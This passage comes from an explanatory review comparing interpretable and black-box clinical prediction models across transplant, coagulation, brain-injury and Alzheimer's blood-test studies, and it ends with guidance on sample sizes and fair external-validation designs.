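Suppose the average log-odds are −2.2. Setting everyone's creatinine clearance to 25 raises the average to −1.5, an effect of +0.7, and placing everyone in intensive care has an effect of +0.4 alone. If making both changes raises the average to −0.9, the combined effect is +1.3. The separate effects add up to +1.1, so the interaction is +0.2.

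The finished chart computes

log-odds of death = b + Σ_k β_k φ_k

where each φ is an effect taken from the black box and each β is a weight fitted to the deaths. The chart leaves out any pattern that involves three or more measurements at once.

Twenty-two measurements give 22 possible single effects and 231 possible pairwise interactions. Pigot and colleagues chose the penalty that gave the fewest terms while keeping at least 99.8% of the best AUROC on the 2017–2019 patients. The neural network's chart still had 20 single effects and 10 interactions and fills five pages.

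To shorten the charts, the researchers increased the penalty until only 5 to 11 terms remained, none of them interactions. They then trained a small neural network in which each part receives only one of the remaining measurements. This network relearns the shape of each effect from the recorded deaths, so the short chart takes only its list of measurements from the black box.

In the neural network's short chart, one point equals 0.1 of log-odds. A hypothetical patient gets 9.4 points for being on a ventilator, 7.2 for a creatinine clearance of 25 and 4.2 for a 60-year-old donor. All ten terms add up to 39.8 points, or 3.98 of log-odds. Adding the starting value of −2.24 gives 1.74, which corresponds to a risk of 85%.

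### Results on later transplants

Pigot and colleagues decided in advance that a chart should keep at least 90% of the amount by which the original model's AUROC exceeded 0.5. XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.646, so its chart needed at least 0.631. The table shows results for the 2020–2022 patients. The 95% intervals extend about 0.02 either way for each AUROC and about 4 to 6 deaths for the death figures.

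| Original model | AUROC, original | AUROC, full chart | AUROC, short chart | Deaths per 100 predicted: original, full, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMPACT | 0.619 | 0.630 | 0.620 | 64, 86, 90 |
| Logistic regression | 0.620 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 82, 85, 88 |
| Neural network | 0.645 | 0.646 | 0.641 | 81, 85, 89 |
| Random forest | 0.642 | 0.641 | 0.624 | 81, 92, 86 |
| XGBoost | 0.646 | 0.644 | 0.646 | 88, 87, 90 |

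All five full charts met the criterion, even at the lower end of the confidence interval. Among the short charts, only those from XGBoost and logistic regression did. XGBoost's short chart matched the original with 11 single effects.

The patterns that the charts left out improved predictions for the training patients but hardly at all for later ones. On the training patients, the random forest had an AUROC of 0.713 and its full chart 0.671. On the later patients, the difference was 0.001. For XGBoost, the difference shrank from about 0.026 to 0.003. This supports Bohlen and colleagues' explanation, although this study compared different periods rather than different hospitals. It did not test the models on unseen patients from 2000–2016, so it can't measure how much each model's performance fell between periods.

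All the models and charts overestimated risk. IMPACT overestimated it most, predicting an average of about 14.5% when 9.3% of patients died. Its chart did better because PRiSM fitted new weights to the registry's deaths, while the original score used its published weights. Refitting IMPACT directly might have helped as much.

The short charts did correct another fault in the three black boxes, whose high predicted risks were too high and low ones too low. The calibration slope, which is below 1 when predictions are too spread out and above 1 when they are not spread out enough, was between 0.73 and 0.81 for the black boxes and between 0.91 and 1.02 for their short charts.

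A hospital without an existing model would have little reason to train a black box and convert it. A generalised additive model trained directly on the same data had an AUROC of 0.645 (95% interval 0.625–0.664), and an EBM had 0.647 (0.627–0.667). Both did better than logistic regression, and the additive model had no interactions, so curved effects seem to account for nearly all of the black boxes' advantage. PRiSM is more useful for a model already in use, or one whose training data are no longer available.

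### What a chart can inherit

The full chart copies the shape of each effect from the black box, including any mistakes. IMPACT assigns points by thresholds, and its chart reproduced the jumps at bilirubin levels of 17.1, 34.2 and 68.4 µmol/L. If a black box had learned the asthma rule, its chart would reproduce that rule too.

Fitting the weights to real deaths doesn't remove shortcuts, because the black box was trained on the same patients. A shortcut that predicted death in those patients would still predict it in step 3 and would probably stay in the chart.

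The averaging in step 1 can also introduce errors. To measure the effect of a ventilator, PRiSM marks every patient as being on one, including people who were waiting for a heart at home. The training data contain few or no patients on ventilators at home, so the black box's output for them may be meaningless. Pigot and colleagues acknowledge this problem but argue that badly distorted charts would have performed poorly on the later patients.

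Filled-in values are another possible source of error. Albumin was missing for 26% of the training patients and 57% of the patients used to choose the penalty, so the shape of its effect, and perhaps its place in the chart, depends partly on estimates.

A chart doesn't reproduce the black box's prediction for each patient, so approval of the black box doesn't automatically cover the chart. A simple model trained to imitate the black box's predictions would match them more closely, but it would also copy their miscalibration. Many published "machine-learning nomograms" retain much less of the black box, because their developers use it only to rank the measurements, then fit an ordinary logistic regression to the top ones.

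### Coagulation tests at two other hospitals

Black-box models still outperformed interpretable ones at new hospitals in a study of blood-clotting tests, but the study's design made it easy for models to transfer. In *Disease classification via interpretable machine learning based on multi-center routine coagulation test*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 6,301 samples from Chinese hospitals, covering ten diseases. Their models used age and eight clotting measurements to identify heart-valve disease (427 samples) or lung infection (790). The researchers trained the models on patients from eight hospitals and tested them on patients from two others.

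XGBoost, LightGBM (both boosted-tree programs) and random forests performed best in both cross-validation and the outside test. A single decision tree did clearly worse in cross-validation. Dong and colleagues did not test logistic regression or an additive model, so we can't tell from this study whether a better interpretable model would have matched the ensembles. The word "interpretable" in the paper's title refers mainly to SHAP and an inspection of the single tree.

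| LightGBM | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, two other hospitals | F1, cross-validation | F1, two other hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valve disease | 0.950 | 0.949 | 0.889 | 0.926 |
| Lung infection | 0.802 | 0.830 | 0.723 | 0.746 |

Dong and colleagues interpret the higher scores as evidence that the models adapted well to differences between hospitals. More likely, the hospitals differed little, since they all used the same model of analyser and all the samples came from the same year. The two test hospitals may also have had patients who were easier to classify.

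Chance could also explain the rise. The paper gives no confidence intervals, but a tenth of the balanced lung-infection data is about 160 patients. At that sample size, an AUROC of 0.83 is uncertain by about 0.06 either way.

For each disease, the researchers selected equal numbers of patients with and without it in both the training and test data, which hides any difference in disease frequency between hospitals. It also makes the F1 scores higher than they would be in practice. If a model correctly classifies 90% of patients with valve disease and 90% of those without, then 90% of its positive results are correct in a balanced sample. In the full collection, where 7% of patients had valve disease, only about 40% would be correct.

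Balancing the data also distorts the predicted risks. Dong and colleagues tested a cut-off of 80% for confident predictions. Even if a model were perfectly calibrated on the balanced data, a predicted 80% risk of valve disease would correspond to an actual risk of about 23% in the full collection.

Dong and colleagues chose these two diseases from the ten because they stood out in plots of the whole dataset, so the test hospitals were not completely held out either.

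The model could also be using a shortcut that works at the test hospitals. Its most important measurement for valve disease was the international normalised ratio (INR), which doctors use to monitor anticoagulant drugs such as warfarin. Many patients with valve disease take these drugs, so the model may mostly detect the treatment. It gave a risk below 1% to a patient who had valve disease but a normal INR of 1.07, and a risk above 99% to a patient who had no valve disease but an INR of 2.79. Doctors at all ten hospitals probably prescribe these drugs for similar reasons, so testing at two of them would not reveal the problem. The model would be least useful for patients whose valve disease no doctor has yet found or treated.

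### Fifteen studies of brain injury

Gravesteijn, Nieboer and colleagues (2020) tested models on many more groups of patients in an older comparison, *Machine learning algorithms performed no better than regression models for prognostication*. They used data from 11,022 patients with moderate or severe brain injury in 15 studies conducted between 1984 and 2004, and predicted death within six months from 11 measurements, including age, pupil reactions and CT findings. They trained each model on 14 studies, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until every study had served as the test. They also trained models on all 15 studies and tested them on patients from CENTER-TBI, which ran from 2014 to 2018.

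| Model | AUROC for death, study left out | AUROC for death, CENTER-TBI |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.81 (0.79–0.84) | 0.82 (0.79–0.84) |
| Neural network | 0.81 (0.79–0.84) | 0.82 (0.79–0.84) |
| Boosted trees | 0.81 (0.79–0.84) | 0.83 (0.81–0.86) |
| Random forest | 0.79 (0.77–0.82) | 0.81 (0.78–0.84) |

Gravesteijn and colleagues found that 97% of the variation in AUROC across the left-out studies came from which study they tested on and only 2% from the choice of model. Calibration also depended mainly on the study. In CENTER-TBI, the odds of death were on average 44% lower than the models predicted.

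For predicting death or severe disability, the AUROC of logistic regression fell from 0.82 on the internal test to 0.77 in CENTER-TBI, while that of boosted trees fell from 0.81 to 0.78. The confidence intervals overlap, so the trees' smaller drop isn't evidence that they transfer better.

The models probably tied because the black boxes had little extra to learn about how these measurements relate to death. Allowing curved effects improved the fit of a logistic regression in only 7 of the 16 studies, and allowing interactions helped less often. Gravesteijn and colleagues caution that flexible models might do better with many more measurements.

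### When simple and complex models tie

Recent studies also suggest that simple and complex models perform about equally well when a few measurements provide most of the information. *Information rather than architecture* compared ten kinds of model for finding precancerous changes in the cervix, and none did better than logistic regression. Removing the clinician's assessment lowered logistic regression's AUROC by about 0.07, far more than switching to any other model did. In a small outside cohort, logistic regression scored 0.710 and a pretrained foundation model 0.716, but only 34 women in that cohort had precancerous changes.

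New measurements can make a much larger difference. *The CBI-M framework for characterization of traumatic brain injury* reports that adding blood markers to clinical signs in CENTER-TBI raised the AUROC for detecting abnormal CT scans from 0.76 to 0.90.

As the transplant results show, logistic regression falls behind black-box models when effects are curved, but additive models do not. With small samples, interpretable models can outperform black-box ones. *Peripheral endocrine–nutritional machine learning signature predicts short-term response to neoadjuvant immunochemotherapy* used five markers in 738 patients with stomach cancer. On outside patients, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.830 (0.78–0.87), compared with 0.792 for XGBoost, despite XGBoost's near-perfect training score.

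Training at many sites should also narrow the performance gap between interpretable and black-box models, because models are then less likely to learn patterns peculiar to one hospital. This is consistent with the tie in the brain-injury study and with the black boxes' larger performance losses between Dresden and Boston, where each model was trained on data from one hospital. But none of these studies varied only the number of training sites.

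Models trained at a single site can also tie. *Comparative machine learning to predict acute kidney injury in traumatic brain injury* built models on the Boston database, then tested them on 3,067 patients from 208 US hospitals. XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.620 (0.603–0.637) and logistic regression 0.610 (0.593–0.627), while a single decision tree had only 0.563 (0.546–0.581). The measurements contained so little information that XGBoost and logistic regression had little room to differ.

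Complex models sometimes outperform simpler ones at new hospitals. In *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026), boosted trees predicted death in intensive care with a median AUROC of 0.817 across 115 hospitals, compared with 0.775 for APACHE IVa, an established severity score. Part of this difference may come from comparing a newly trained model with an older fixed score. An additive model trained on the same data would have been a fairer comparison. The available information also mattered. APACHE IVa includes its own assessment of consciousness, and it outperformed the trees (0.795 to 0.768) among patients with no Glasgow Coma Scale on record.

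## A blood test for Alzheimer's disease

In January 2026, the companies Goodfire and Prima Mente described a readable model for detecting Alzheimer's disease from DNA in blood. They studied a deep network that does the same task, concluded that it relied mostly on the lengths of the DNA fragments, and built a logistic regression from those lengths. The regression took even less from a black box than the short charts in the heart-transplant study, which took a list of measurements and learned everything else from patient records. On 25 people from a second study, the regression had an AUROC of 0.78. But the companies compared it only with other readable models, so the result doesn't show whether it generalizes better than the network.

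### How Pleiades classifies a patient

Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood. Some of the letters in this cell-free DNA carry a methyl group, a small chemical tag that helps control which genes a cell uses. The pattern of tags differs between cell types, so it gives clues about whether a fragment came from, say, a neuron or an immune cell.

Pleiades is Prima Mente's neural network for methylated DNA. *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* (Niki, Nalmpantis and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions, the largest with 7 billion parameters, trained on 1.9 trillion tokens. Each token is either a DNA letter or a mark for a methyl group. The network learns to predict the next token in a sequence and then to reconstruct sequences, so this stage of training needs no diagnoses.

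A second network uses Pleiades to classify patients:

1. From the millions of fragments in a blood sample, keep those from regions of the genome where methylation differs between cell types relevant to Alzheimer's disease.
2. Run each fragment through Pleiades to get an embedding (a list of numbers).
3. Combine the embeddings of all the fragments from each region into one embedding, giving more weight to some fragments than to others.
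4. Combine the regions into one embedding for the patient in the same way, and use it to predict whether the patient has Alzheimer's disease.

Prima Mente trained this classifier on samples from 81 people in an Oxford University study. About half had a clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease, and the two groups were similar in age and sex. The samples contained more than 30 billion fragments, but the classifier still had only 81 people to learn from. Niki and colleagues acknowledged that it was hard to tell which biological mechanisms the predictions reflected, according to *BioByte 127*, a Decoding Bio newsletter that summarised the preprint.

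### What Goodfire found in the network

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* begins with probes, simple models that predict a known property of a fragment from its embedding. The probes predicted a fragment's length and methylation accurately, but its place in the genome less accurately.

To find out which of this information the classifier used, Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each embedding as a sum of a few patterns, called features. It approximates an embedding x as

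x ≈ Wa + b

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, a lists how active each feature is, and b is a constant. Training makes the sum as close to x as possible while keeping all but a few entries of a at zero.

Suppose an embedding is (1.2, 1.6) and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The embedding equals 1.2 times the first direction plus 1.6 times the second, but it also equals 2 times the third, which is sparser because it uses only one feature. If the third feature is active only for short fragments, researchers can label it "short fragment". They have to work out what each feature responds to after training the autoencoder, whereas people choose the concepts in a concept bottleneck model before training.

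Goodfire then used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. A standard version of this calculation is

contribution of feature i = aᵢ × ∂f/∂aᵢ

where f is the classifier's output. The contribution is large if the feature is active and a small change in it would alter the prediction. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

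Goodfire had expected methylation to be the most important signal, because earlier research had linked it to Alzheimer's disease. Fragment length had not been linked to the disease, although cancer researchers already use it. Pleiades can detect length without being given it as a separate measurement, because each fragment enters the network as a sequence.

A DNA fragment's length can carry biological information. In a cell, DNA winds around spools of protein called nucleosomes. About 147 letters wrap around each spool, and the link to the next one brings the total to about 167, a typical length for cell-free DNA. When Goodfire plotted the embeddings, the fragments formed a U-shaped curve ordered by length, and its curvature seemed to change near these two lengths. The evidence is unclear because Goodfire describes 167 once as a point of minimum curvature and once as a peak.

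### From nine features to eleven measurements

The logistic regression doesn't use the nine features. Goodfire calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions, including the median and the share of fragments shorter than 147 letters. This gave 2,478 candidate measurements, far too many for 81 people.

To reduce the number of measurements, Goodfire drew 100 random resamples of the 81 people and selected the most informative measurements in each. The regression used the eleven that were selected in at least 90 resamples. Many of these concerned fragments shorter than the stretch of DNA that wraps around a nucleosome.

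This procedure removes measurements that look predictive only because of a few unusual people, but it can't remove a pattern peculiar to the whole group, because every resample comes from the same 81 people. Even if none of the 2,478 measurements were related to Alzheimer's disease, the best of them would probably reach an AUROC of about 0.7 by chance in a group of this size. The score on the training patients is therefore weak evidence for the model, and stronger evidence has to come from new patients.

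Goodfire calls this step distillation. The word usually means training a small model to imitate a large one's predictions, but Goodfire seems to have fitted the regression to the patients' diagnoses. Goodfire used Pleiades only to choose what to measure. Researchers could have tested fragment length without examining the network's internals, so a good result for the regression supports fragment length as a marker more than it supports Goodfire's account of how Pleiades works.

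### The test on 25 people

The test patients came from OPTIMA, the Oxford Project to Investigate Memory and Ageing. They differed from the training patients in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them, and their samples may have been collected and sequenced differently. Testing on them counts as external validation, although both groups came from Oxford.

Goodfire used the same selection procedure to build regressions from two other kinds of measurement, methylation in each region and the estimated share of fragments from each cell type. A cell type's share could rise if those cells were dying.

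| Measurements used | AUROC on OPTIMA (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 (0.56–0.95) |
| Methylation | 0.55 (0.29–0.79) |
| Cell type | 0.54 (0.31–0.78) |
| Length and methylation | 0.84 (0.67–0.99) |
| Length and cell type | 0.83 (0.65–0.96) |
| All three | 0.84 (0.66–0.97) |

Fragment length did better than chance, since its interval lies above 0.5. Its lead over methylation is less certain. With intervals this wide, a gap of 0.23 could arise by chance about 15% of the time if the two results were independent. A test that accounted for both models scoring the same people might give a clearer answer, but Goodfire doesn't report one.

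There is even less evidence that the other measurements add anything to fragment length. They raised the AUROC by 0.06. If about half of the 25 people have Alzheimer's disease, moving one patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom would change the AUROC by 0.08.

Methylation may also perform better with other methods. Goodfire built its own methylation measurements and did not test other groups' published classifiers. *Native Methylation Sequencing for Detection and Monitoring of Alzheimer's Disease* describes a different approach that uses the methylation patterns of six types of nerve and support cell to identify where DNA fragments came from. Its developers applied it to 219 blood samples from people with Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson's disease or motor neurone disease (ALS) and from controls.

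### The missing result for Pleiades

All six models in the table are logistic regressions, so the table compares kinds of measurement, not an interpretable model with a black box. That second comparison needs the AUROC of the Pleiades classifier on the same 25 people, which is missing. An AUROC of 0.65 would probably mean that the interpretable model had avoided patterns peculiar to the training group, while 0.90 would mean that reducing the network to eleven measurements had lost a lot of useful information.

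Goodfire doesn't give this figure. The preprint's abstract reports only that Pleiades detected Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease with high accuracy. The abstract of *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model*, a later paper at the machine-learning conference ICML (2026), mentions cell-free DNA but gives no Alzheimer's result.

Figures reported elsewhere don't fill the gap. Decoding Bio's *BioByte 146* gives an AUROC of 0.82 from the preprint and describes the readable model's 0.84 as approaching the network's performance, but it doesn't identify the patients on whom the 0.82 was measured. They were probably from the Oxford training study. If so, the comparison is between an internal result for the black box and an external one for the readable model. The biotechnology magazine GEN reports a "success rate" of 89% for Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease,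 rising to 97% when Prima Mente added protein markers. It doesn't define the rate, which could be accuracy, AUROC or something else.

Neither model's drop can be calculated either. For the regression, Goodfire reports strong performance on the training set but no internal test.

### Disease or sample handling?

Goodfire warns that fragment length might reflect how the samples were collected instead of the disease. This is a serious possibility with cell-free DNA, because white blood cells break down and release long pieces of DNA if a blood sample stands too long before processing. If the Oxford researchers had drawn patients' blood in a clinic and controls' blood elsewhere, for example, the delay could have differed between the groups. Pleiades could then have learned to detect the delay instead of the disease, and Goodfire would still have been correct that the network relied on fragment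 length.

Goodfire tried to limit such effects by replacing each measurement with its rank among the same person's 354 regions. Suppose the median lengths in three regions are 160, 165 and 170 letters, which rank 1, 2 and 3. If a laboratory's method adds five letters to every median, the ranks stay the same. Ranking doesn't help if handling affects some regions more than others.

The OPTIMA result is some evidence against a shortcut, because a difference in sample handling would help the model there only if it recurred in that separate study. It might recur if both studies recruited patients through clinics and controls in some other way. Records of how long each tube stood before processing would allow a direct check.

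Goodfire also tested its final classifier on people with and without Parkinson's disease and got an AUROC of 0.51 (0.41–0.62). Goodfire suggests that the signal is specific to Alzheimer's disease and might help to tell the two diseases apart. But a difference in how samples were handled, if found only in the Alzheimer's studies, would give the same result. Researchers would have to test the classifier on a group that includes patients with each disease to show that it can distinguish them.

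### Further validation and the UK study

Both companies have a commercial interest in the result. Prima Mente is developing the test, and Goodfire sells the kind of analysis that led to it. Goodfire's sales page, *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*, presents Prima Mente as a customer. It also says that the markers are still being validated experimentally and that a publication will follow. The research article mentions validation in larger groups of patients, but no results seem to be public yet.

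Prima Mente is also sponsoring SANDBOX, a UK study of people waiting for a memory clinic appointment. According to the Health Research Authority's *Project SANDBOX*, it combines blood markers, including epigenetic ones such as methylation, with online memory tests and an AI risk assessment. The study received a favourable ethics opinion in March 2025 and is due to last three years. MediWales' *Groundbreaking research study into earlier diagnosis of dementia opens in Wales* (2025) reports that the first site was opening that October, with a target of 1,000 patients, and that the new tests would not replace standard NHS care. GEN reports 15 sites, but their start dates differ. NHS Lothian's *SANDBOX* lists Edinburgh as still setting up, with a start date of September 2026.

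These patients would give the fragment-length model a harder and more useful test than OPTIMA did. They all have memory or thinking problems but no dementia diagnosis, so the model couldn't succeed just by separating people with established disease from healthy volunteers. However, the official summary focuses on whether the new pathway is feasible, affordable and acceptable, and doesn't mention fragment length. SANDBOX would validate the readable model only if researchers fixed its eleven measurements and their weights beforehand, then compared its predictions with later diagnoses.

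A DNA test would also have to improve on existing blood tests. Rutgers Brain Health Institute's *FDA Clears Fourth New Blood Test to Diagnose Alzheimer’s* (2026) reports that the FDA had cleared four by September 2026. The first, cleared in May 2025, measures two proteins linked to the disease, p-tau217 and beta-amyloid. Niki and colleagues report that Pleiades adds useful information to protein markers, but Goodfire did not test whether the eleven length measurements do the same.

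### Sparse features in patient records from Latin America

Researchers have also used a sparse autoencoder to explain a black box's predictions without replacing it. Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience*, turned patients' records into text and trained the language model ModernBERT to recognise Alzheimer's disease from it. The training records came from ADNI, a large North American study, and the outside records from BrainLat, a collection from several Latin American countries.

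Different attribution methods often identify different words in a record as important. Mamalakis and colleagues applied six of these methods to the model's last layer, directly and through sparse features, and trained another network to combine the results into one explanation. They then used the autoencoder and this network on BrainLat without further training.

The main measure was how much an explanation changes when the record changes slightly, so lower scores mean steadier explanations. For ADNI patients with Alzheimer's disease, the combined method scored 5.05 without sparse features and 1.62 with them. On BrainLat, the version with sparse features scored 0.68. The autoencoder barely changed the scores of simpler methods. For example, multiplying gradients by activity, as in the formula above, scored 5.61 without the autoencoder and 5.63 with it.

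The diagnoses transferred much less well than the explanations. ModernBERT was 72% accurate on ADNI and 55% on BrainLat. Retraining the whole language model on BrainLat raised its accuracy there to about 84%.

A model can therefore give steady explanations and still predict poorly. The measure doesn't check whether an explanation is right, so a method that highlighted the same words in every record would get a perfect score. Mamalakis and colleagues examined the content of the explanations by showing the highlighted text to ChatGPT. It found more memory-test results and other clinical signs when the method used sparse features, and more artefacts, such as the number of instructions, when it didn't. No clinician judged the explanations, although the researchers plan to involve clinicians in later work.

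## How to design a fair comparison

Many studies so far can't show whether interpretability affected performance, because the models they compared also differed in other ways. For example, CLEAR was trained on newer X-rays than CheXzero, and AsymMirai's final step was trained on different patients than Mirai's. Researchers can avoid most of these problems by settling the design before they see any results from outside hospitals.

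### The protocol

1. Write down the clinical question: which patients, what outcome, when the doctor needs the prediction and what decision depends on it. Choose one primary measure and the smallest difference that would matter.
2. Pick several outside hospitals and set their data aside. Check that neither model's pretraining data include them, as CLEAR's included Stanford.
3. Give both models the same training patients, labels, measurements and pretrained network.
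4. Tune both models with equal effort, using only data from the source hospitals.
5. Lock both models, including the steps that prepare the data, the rules for missing values and any cut-offs.
6. Run both models once at every outside hospital and publish all the results.

The primary measure could be performance at the new hospital or how much performance drops there, depending on the question. Researchers who chose the measure after seeing the results for deaths in Dresden and Boston could have reported either the EBM or logistic regression as the better model.

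Using the same pretrained network for both models matters because the choice of network can affect results more than the concept layer does, as it did in Yan and colleagues' test in which the link with sex was reversed.

Unequal tuning can make one of two equally good models look better. Suppose the AUROC varies between settings with a standard deviation of 0.01. On average, the best of 50 settings will score about 0.022 above the mean, and the best of five about 0.012 above it. Researchers could equalize tuning effort by giving each model the same number of settings or the same computing time. Neither is perfectly fair, since a deep network has more settings to search than a logistic regression, so they should state in the plan which they will use.

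If a model is tuned on the outside data, those data no longer show how it performs on unseen patients. When there are several source hospitals, researchers can instead leave out one at a time and choose the settings that work best on the hospitals left out. This favours settings that transfer to new hospitals and keeps the test hospitals unseen.

Some studies also adapt models to the new hospital. Both models should then be adapted on the same local patients and tested on patients who weren't used for adaptation.

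### Separating structure from knowledge

A concept model usually differs from a black box in having a bottleneck and in being trained on concept labels. Separating the effects of these two differences requires four models.

| Model | Learns from concept labels | Has a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary black box | No | No |
| Black box trained on the concepts | Yes | No |
| Bottleneck with meaningless concepts | No | Yes |
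| Concept bottleneck model | Yes | Yes |

The second model predicts the concepts during training but can use any of its internal features for the diagnosis. Yang and colleagues' LSL, a control of this kind, achieved most of KnoBo's gain on X-rays with the link reversed.

The third model has as many scores as the real concept model, but they have no medical meaning. Researchers can build it by training the scores on the diagnosis alone or by shuffling the concept labels among the patients before training. If a model with shuffled labels still predicts well, information about the diagnosis must be leaking through its scores.

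Suppose the four models, in the order of the table, are 70%, 78%, 71% and 80% accurate at a new hospital. Concept labels add eight or nine percentage points and the bottleneck adds one or two, so most of the benefit comes from the medical knowledge in the labels. If the results were 70%, 70%, 70% and 80%, the benefit would require both the labels and the bottleneck.

### Concept accuracy at the new hospital

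To check the concept detectors, doctors at the new hospital should label the concepts for a random sample of patients, without seeing the model's scores or the diagnosis. A second doctor should label some of the same patients, because disagreement between doctors limits how closely any model can match them. If a detector is about 90% accurate, 140 labelled patients are enough to estimate its accuracy to within five percentage points.

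Researchers should also measure concept accuracy separately for patients with and without the disease. Suppose 80% of cancers and 10% of benign masses have a spiky edge. A detector could ignore the edge and use other signs of cancer to label every cancer "spiky" and every benign mass "not spiky". It would be right about the edge in 80% of cancers and 90% of benign masses, or 85% overall if the two groups are equally large. But among cancers its AUROC for a spiky edge would be 0.5, because it gives them all the same label.

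### How many patients a test needs

The Hanley–McNeil formula estimates the standard error (SE) of an AUROC from the AUROC itself and the numbers of patients with and without the outcome. *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices*, a study of severe lung failure, uses it in this form:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

Here A is the AUROC, n₁ is the number of patients with the outcome (cases) and n₀ is the number without it (controls). Q₁ = A/(2 − A) estimates the chance that two random cases both rank above one random control. Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) estimates the chance that one random case ranks above two random controls.

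For an AUROC of 0.78, A² is 0.608, Q₁ is 0.639 and Q₂ is 0.684. With 12 cases and 13 controls, the formula's numerator is 0.172 + 0.340 + 0.902 = 1.414. Dividing by 12 × 13 = 156 gives 0.0091, and the square root is a standard error of about 0.095. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 0.59 to 0.97. The Alzheimer's test on 25 people had this AUROC and an interval about as wide.

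With 160 cases and 160 controls, the standard error is 0.026 and the interval is about ±0.05. Grolleau, Tibshirani and Chen (2025), in *powerROC*, recommend an interval no wider than this.

The formula is less reliable for very small samples. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compares it with DeLong's method, which uses the actual ranking, on 40 drug-screening datasets. The two methods agreed closely overall but differed most on the datasets with only eight and sixteen positives. *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification* also warns that such formulas can understate the uncertainty when one patient contributes several lesions.

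If an outcome is rare, the total number of patients matters as well as the number of cases. *A note on closed-form solutions for estimating sample size* (2026) gives reasons to prefer Newcombe's formula to the related one by Hanley and McNeil for planning a validation study. The two formulas agree when cases and controls are equal in number. If only 10% of patients have the outcome, an interval of ±0.05 around 0.78 requires about 910 patients by Newcombe's formula and 1,210 by Hanley and McNeil's.

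Calibration can require more patients than the AUROC does. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) describes a method by Riley and colleagues that calculates a sample size for each measure and uses the largest. For the ratio of observed to predicted outcomes, O/E, the formula is

SE of log(O/E) = √[(1 − φ) / (Nφ)]

where N is the number of patients and φ is the share with the outcome. With 910 patients and an outcome in 10%, the ratio is uncertain by about 20% either way. Reducing this to 10% takes about 3,800 patients.

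### Comparing two models on the same patients

Both models should make predictions for the same patients. If a patient is hard to classify, both models will probably do badly, and much of this shared luck cancels when researchers subtract one AUROC from the other. The variance of the difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

where the covariance, Cov(A, B), measures how much the two AUROCs rise and fall together from one sample to another. DeLong's test estimates it from the patients' predictions.

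Suppose two models score the same patients, each AUROC has an SE of 0.026, and the correlation between the AUROCs is 0.8. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is then ±0.032. If the models had scored separate groups of patients, it would be ±0.072.

Grolleau and colleagues give the example of comparing two models that predict death in intensive care, with expected AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.78. If a fifth of the patients die, testing both models on the same 770 patients gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing them on separate groups would take more than 5,000 patients per model, according to Newcombe's formula.

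A small study can find no significant difference between two models even when one is worse. In the example with an uncertainty of ±0.032, an observed difference of zero is compatible with a true deficit of 0.03. The plan should therefore state the largest acceptable deficit, and the whole uncertainty interval should lie within that limit.

Comparing the models' drops takes more data, because it involves four AUROCs:

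(A_home − A_new) − (B_home − B_new) = (A_home − B_home) − (A_new − B_new)

The difference between two models' drops in performance is the change in one model's lead over the other. For breast masses, VGG16 led IAIA-BL by 0.04 at Duke and 0.06 at Emory, so its drop was 0.02 smaller. Because the home and new hospitals have different patients, the uncertainties of the two leads combine. If each lead is uncertain by ±0.032, the difference between the drops is uncertain by ±0.045. A study can therefore be large enough to show which model is better at the new hospital but too small to show which one dropped less.

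A fair comparison tests the difference between the two models' drops in AUROC directly, because one drop can be significant and the other not even when they are as close as 0.05 and 0.04. Researchers can do this by repeatedly drawing random samples of patients, with replacement, from each hospital and recalculating all four AUROCs each time. All images from one patient should stay together in these samples.

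### Counting hospitals

For a claim about hospitals in general, each hospital's difference between the two models counts as one observation. With k hospitals of similar size, the 95% interval for the average difference is

average difference ± t × s/√k

where s is the standard deviation of the differences between hospitals. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution and is very large when there are few hospitals. *Machine Learning for Live-Birth Prediction After IVF/ICSI From Structured Clinical Data* (2026), a meta-analysis of models for fertility treatment, uses the same kind of interval and takes at most one estimate from each study.

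The table assumes that s is 0.03.

| Outside hospitals | t | Uncertainty in the average difference |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | ±0.270 |
| 5 | 2.78 | ±0.037 |
| 10 | 2.26 | ±0.021 |
| 20 | 2.09 | ±0.014 |

Testing at two hospitals gives almost no information about the average difference between the models. Even with results from ten, the difference at the next hospital remains highly uncertain. If one model leads by an average of 0.03 across ten hospitals, its lead at an eleventh could plausibly be anywhere from −0.04 to +0.10.

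A claim about a type of model, such as EBMs in general, involves further uncertainty because different training patients would have produced a different model. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, separate the two sources:

total variance = variance between possible models + average variance from the test sample

One study used a logistic regression to predict death within 30 days of a heart attack, with 1,231 training patients and 1,717 test patients from another region. The model's AUROC was 0.780. The 95% interval was 0.732 to 0.828 when it included only uncertainty from the test sample, and 0.718 to 0.842 when it also included uncertainty about the model. The interval for the calibration slope widened much more, from 0.91–1.34 to 0.67–1.58.

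The narrower interval suits a hospital considering one finished model. Researchers comparing types of model need the wider one, which they can estimate by retraining every model on many random resamples of the training patients. Ideally, they would also repeat the study with training patients from different hospitals.

### Calibration and net benefit

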